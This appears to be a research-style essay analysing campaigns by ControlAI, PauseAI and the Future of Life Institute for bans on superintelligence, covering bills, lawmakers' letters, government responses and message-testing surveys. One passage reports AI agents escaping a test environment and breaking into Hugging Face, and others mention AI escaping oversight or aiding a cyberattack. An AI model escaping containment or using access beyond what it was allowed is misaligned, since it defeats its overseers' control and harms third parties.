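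The bill is unlikely to pass. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that such bills very rarely become law without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that MPs often use them to raise awareness. Sobel admitted in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill might not produce an international agreement.

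On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers went further than the campaign statement and asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue a treaty. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Some of them, including Butler, Foster and Goldsmith, had already signed the campaign statement. This is better evidence for Alfour's plan than the earlier signatures, because he wanted lawmakers to keep agreeing as the requests got harder, and a substantial group did.

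### The government's response

The government said the bill was not the right approach. It had not kept the promise in the campaign statement either. Asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth and the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described the government as unable to agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

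ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office and given it a draft bill, but it has far less access to ministers than the AI industry has. For the period from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. As lgonza rightly cautions, such meetings do not prove undue influence.

Burnham then changed his position, but did not back a ban. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, the journalist Josh Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). He also wants a G20 agreement in 2027. That overlaps with the September letter, but Britain will hold the G20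 presidency that year, so the G20 was an obvious place to start even without ControlAI.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. Samuel Buteau, who leads this work, previously worked with Bengio at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Buteau alone briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026. Miotti says the group's work led to a series of parliamentary hearings, at which Miotti, Buteau, Leahy and representatives of MIRI and FLI testified. ControlAI has also started a Canadian campaign for a ban.

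In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, according to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The first half of the bill's definition is much broader than ControlAI's British definition, and the pause is closer to what PauseAI wants.

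There is no good evidence that ControlAI helped to write this bill. ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, and more than 195,000 messages from constituents, but it does not claim a part in the bill. It does take credit for advising on the British amendment. Pinsent Masons reports that the group was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but does not name Sanders or Casar as partners. ControlAI's briefings may have made the idea behind the bill more familiar in Congress. Pinsent Masons thought the bill was unlikely to get far there because the Republican majority favours AI development.

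### Briefings or events?

Lawmakers also had alarming news to react to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sobel opened his case for the bill with this attack, and Berger cited it too. But the plan for a ban predated the attack. By May, ControlAI had drafted the ban, helped with the kill-switch amendment and gained its 125 supporters.

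The warnings from Anthropic researchers in September raise a similar problem of timing, because Sobel had already announced the bill in July. *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (International Business Times UK, 2026) linked the letter to Burnham with an Anthropic insider's warning about human extinction. That warning may have helped to attract signatures or press coverage.

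Events probably influenced Prime Minister Burnham more than any campaign group did. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he cited evidence of AI's role in a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. The government's own AI Security Institute had also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

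PauseAI's leaders expect briefings to stall without pressure from voters, and Saskia Bricmont asked them for that kind of support. So far, voters have played a small part in ControlAI's British results. Its subscribers there sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with only five to ten of the 125 signatures. But a Labour MP could sign the campaign statement without opposing the government. Voting for a ban that the prime minister rejects would be much harder, and letters from constituents might make more difference in such a vote.

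## How have they dealt with a wider case against superintelligence?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". FLI does not explain how to measure either condition. A government that adopted the ban would have to decide how many scientists can dissent before there is no consensus, and whether to measure public support by a vote or a poll.

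FLI gives its reasons in a short preamble. It grants that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity, then lists worries about superintelligence: people becoming economically obsolete and disempowered; losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; risks to national security; and, last, "even potential human extinction". None of these harms appears in the demand itself, so an actor can sign to protect people's livelihoods, and a priest out of concern for human dignity, even if both think extinction is far-fetched.

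The condition about public support widens the case further. Under FLI's terms, the ban would continue for as long as the public did not want superintelligence, however safe it was. If the only objection were that superintelligence might kill everyone, there would be no reason to continue the ban once engineers knew how to make it safe. PauseAI had already asked for something similar, since its pause would also last until the public had democratic control over AI.

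The wider case attracted an unusual mix of people. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories Hinton and Bengio, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the actor Stephen Fry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Some signed because of the risk of extinction, the same reason ControlAI gives. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes that he thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and that he also fears losing control over the future.

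The total had passed 120,000 just over a month after the release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025). That count is a year old, so the total is probably higher now. It includes names that the campaign group Ekō collected. Those names seem to go through lighter checks, as plex noted in a forum post about the release, *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025).

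### How the two groups responded

PauseAI welcomed the statement and asked its readers to sign. In *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, PauseAI called the demand "closely aligned" with its own and said many people in the group had signed, but did not name them. It also displays the statement on its home page beside the CAIS statement.

FLI had obtained signatures that PauseAI could not easily get. When someone compared PauseAI's public statement unfavourably with FLI's, Fournes replied that FLI had spent $17 million in 2024 and could reach far more people. He added that people like Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle ground. Bengio signed FLI's demand, which asks for much the same thing as PauseAI.

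ControlAI was friendly but more reserved. In a footnote to their April 2026 funding plan, Miotti and colleagues call the FLI statement "great", but note that no statement since the one from CAIS has been signed by both top scientists and the heads of the top AI companies. They do not say whether they signed it. The missing names matter to ControlAI because its briefings open with the company heads. But FLI asked for much more than CAIS had. A chief executive can agree that extinction deserves attention and carry on as before, whereas signing FLI's statement would mean calling for a ban on the company's own goal.

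Miotti and colleagues also think that any statement brings a short burst of news coverage, which fades unless a sustained campaign, such as their own, follows it. The organisations are on good terms, and FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, endorses ControlAI's work on its home page.

In March 2026 ControlAI endorsed an even wider case, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Other endorsers include FLI, an actors' union, a teachers' union, the Congress of Christian Leaders and "Pause AI", which could mean either the global group or PauseAI US. The declaration, which Ekō presents as *Say No To Reckless AI*, opens by describing a future in which machines replace people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs. It also covers childhood, family, faith and the concentration of power. One clause repeats FLI's ban and both its conditions almost word for word.

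ControlAI's endorsement of the declaration seems at odds with its rule that staff have failed if they spend time promoting "job loss" or "AI ethics". It most likely endorsed the declaration because doing so took very little staff time and the text contains the ban it wants. ControlAI appears willing to join people who have other reasons, as long as they make the same central demand and its own staff keep talking about extinction. That is closer to Elmore's idea of a coalition than ControlAI's internal rules suggest.

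### Did their demands change?

There is no good evidence that the FLI statement changed what either group asks for. ControlAI had proposed a ban a year earlier, in *A Narrow Path*. Miotti's TIME article, *THE AI BAN WE NEED* (2025), appeared in print about a month after the FLI statement. It opens by warning that there is no way to control superintelligence and that it could cause human extinction, and it compares the task to the international effort that saved the ozone layer.

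Miotti continued in the same way in 2026. The summary of *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, June 2026) argues that no country has an interest in AI that "could wipe out humanity". Another article by Miotti is titled *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*. In September, Miotti again called on governments to prohibit superintelligence, this time in *TIME*.

ControlAI's newer campaign statements make a stronger demand than the British one. ControlAI asks Canadian lawmakers to support an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence, while the statement British lawmakers sign calls only for binding regulation. ControlAI began its Canadian work around the time FLI published, but it had wanted a ban all along, so FLI's influence is hard to establish. Success in Britain may have made ControlAI more confident about asking for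 one.

In September 2025, shortly before FLI published, PauseAI announced a clearer wording of its public statement, which calls on governments to sign a treaty pausing the training of the most powerful AI. PauseAI stressed that its position had not changed.

PauseAI has made a larger change to how it introduces the risk. In 2026 its chapters ran a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses worries about employment to draw attention to the danger of catastrophe. PauseAI says the campaign is meant not "to save any one job" but to keep humans in charge of the future. The French chapter recruited six partner organisations, collected more than seventy personal testimonies and held three simultaneous demonstrations. A PauseAI staff member had earlier concluded that the group should put extinction first in everything, so this looks like a partial return to an approach it had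 tried and disliked. But PauseAI now attaches its own demand to the jobs message, whereas its earlier appeals to artists were about issues such as copyright.

PauseAI reports one encouraging result with such a mixed audience. It organised its February 2026 march in London with groups that work on the present harms of AI. PauseAI's leaders say that at an assembly afterwards, people who had come because of those harms agreed on a pause without prompting. This report comes from one of the organisers, and people who march and then stay for a discussion are unusually committed. Still, Elmore's approach would predict this kind of result, while ControlAI's plan gives little reason to expect it.

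PauseAI's British chapter is less interested in winning over the wider public. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, it presents itself as concerned with future AI because this attracts people who already share that concern. It leaves mass communication to other organisations and expects progress in AI to bring in most of its new members.

### How narrow is ControlAI's message?

ControlAI says its purpose is to keep humanity in control of advanced AI, which covers more than extinction. A staff member has also written that the race to build superintelligence could lead to war or permanent dictatorship.

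Security is just as prominent in the statements that lawmakers sign. The British campaign statement warns about national and global security. ControlAI's Canadian statement opens with systems that could compromise national security, "escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and mentions extinction in the next paragraph. The German version closely follows the Canadian one and still includes a sentence saying that Canada should negotiate the ban.

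ControlAI's message is narrow in that it leaves out harms caused by existing AI, such as lost jobs and deepfakes, but it does cite several dangers of superintelligence. This focus fits its argument against half-measures, because a retraining scheme would not satisfy someone who fears that an AI could overpower the army. However, appeals to security could encourage the arms race that ControlAI's critics worry about.

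### What message tests can show

The most direct evidence against leading with extinction comes from people who take the danger seriously. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied how to get the public to demand action on AI. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which later endorsed the same declaration as ControlAI.

They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk, which includes extinction. Respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw every message about three times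 on average.

Messages about jobs did best. Those about children also did very well, and all three of them did so consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Those about inequality and mental health were weaker, although one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score. Messages about existential risk scored lowest.

Trippenbach and colleagues state in their summary that existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In their detailed results, however, the theme came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

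Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly through psychology. People avoid thinking about death, find it hard to grasp how quickly exponential growth adds up, and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. People did campaign against nuclear war, but the researchers reply that those campaigners knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The test cannot confirm these explanations, because it measured which messages people preferred, not why.

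The method also makes people choose a best and a worst message, so a message can rank last even if people find all four persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that many people who put jobs first also worry about losing control.

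The survey also did not measure support for a ban. Respondents saw brief messages on a screen, and nobody checked whether they later signed or wrote anything. A single sentence about extinction is also a poor substitute for one of ControlAI's briefings. The test is more relevant to ControlAI's advertising, where people also see a short message with little time to think about it.

ControlAI would mainly answer with its argument against half-measures, that a popular message is no use if people then settle for a weaker law, such as age limits on chatbots. Seismic's focus groups give this some support. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday worries will make AI a more important political issue and so create demand for deeper measures, but ControlAI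 fears that people will only demand measures that address those worries.

In a better experiment, researchers would show some people a message about jobs and others a message about extinction, and ask both groups whether they support a ban. They would then offer both groups a weaker law and see who still wanted the ban. If ControlAI's argument is right, the people who read about extinction would be more likely to keep supporting the ban, even if fewer of them had been interested at the start.

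Existing polls suggest that getting people to prioritise AI is harder than winning their general support. A commenter on plex's post quoted findings that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and that only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. But according to Trippenbach and colleagues, people rank AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. If few people vote on the issue, a government can safely ignore it even when most voters agree.

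### Reaching people through video creators

ControlAI has tried to spread its message through people with large audiences. By April 2026 it had worked with video creators and other content producers 14 times, sometimes paying them. Miotti and colleagues name the science communicator Hank Green and the channel Rational Animations among them, but do not say which collaborations ControlAI paid for. Payment could weaken the message, because viewers may wonder whether a paid creator really believes the warning about extinction.

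Miotti and colleagues put ControlAI's total reach at about 200 million views, paid and unpaid. This figure covers more than the creators' videos, and it counts every view, so one person who saw ten clips adds ten to the total. It also doesn't measure whether anyone was convinced. About 30,000 people have used ControlAI's tools to contact their lawmakers, which is a better sign of commitment, though some of them probably heard of the group in other ways.

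Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a rival campaign, is making the wider case to an even larger audience. It is backed by creators such as Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt, who together have more than 300 million subscribers, though many people presumably follow several of the channels. The campaign raises scams, deepfakes, elections and children's upbringing, along with the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. CAIS has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

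The number of reasons a campaign gives does not seem to determine how much it asks for. Team Human asks for a global slowdown through international agreements, which is less than a ban, and ControlAI might see this as confirmation that wider messages lead to weaker demands. But FLI listed just as many harms as Team Human and still asked for a complete prohibition, while ControlAI asks only for regulation in its British statement, which does not mention jobs or children.

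### Alarm and violence

After the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, one criticism of campaigners was that they had spread alarm faster than they had built coalitions. People who believe everyone is about to die and see no organised way to prevent it may be more tempted to act alone.

PauseAI, which condemned the attack, partly shares the worry. Its leaders argue that public fear of AI is growing anyway, and that people may express it with more hostility if nobody offers them a peaceful way to act. They have promised to publicly cut ties with anyone who advocates violence. But they associate violent language mainly with the broader anti-AI movement, not with warnings about extinction, so they are unlikely to see a wider message as the remedy. A coalition that includes people angry about AI's effect on their jobs would need the same supervision and rules against violence.
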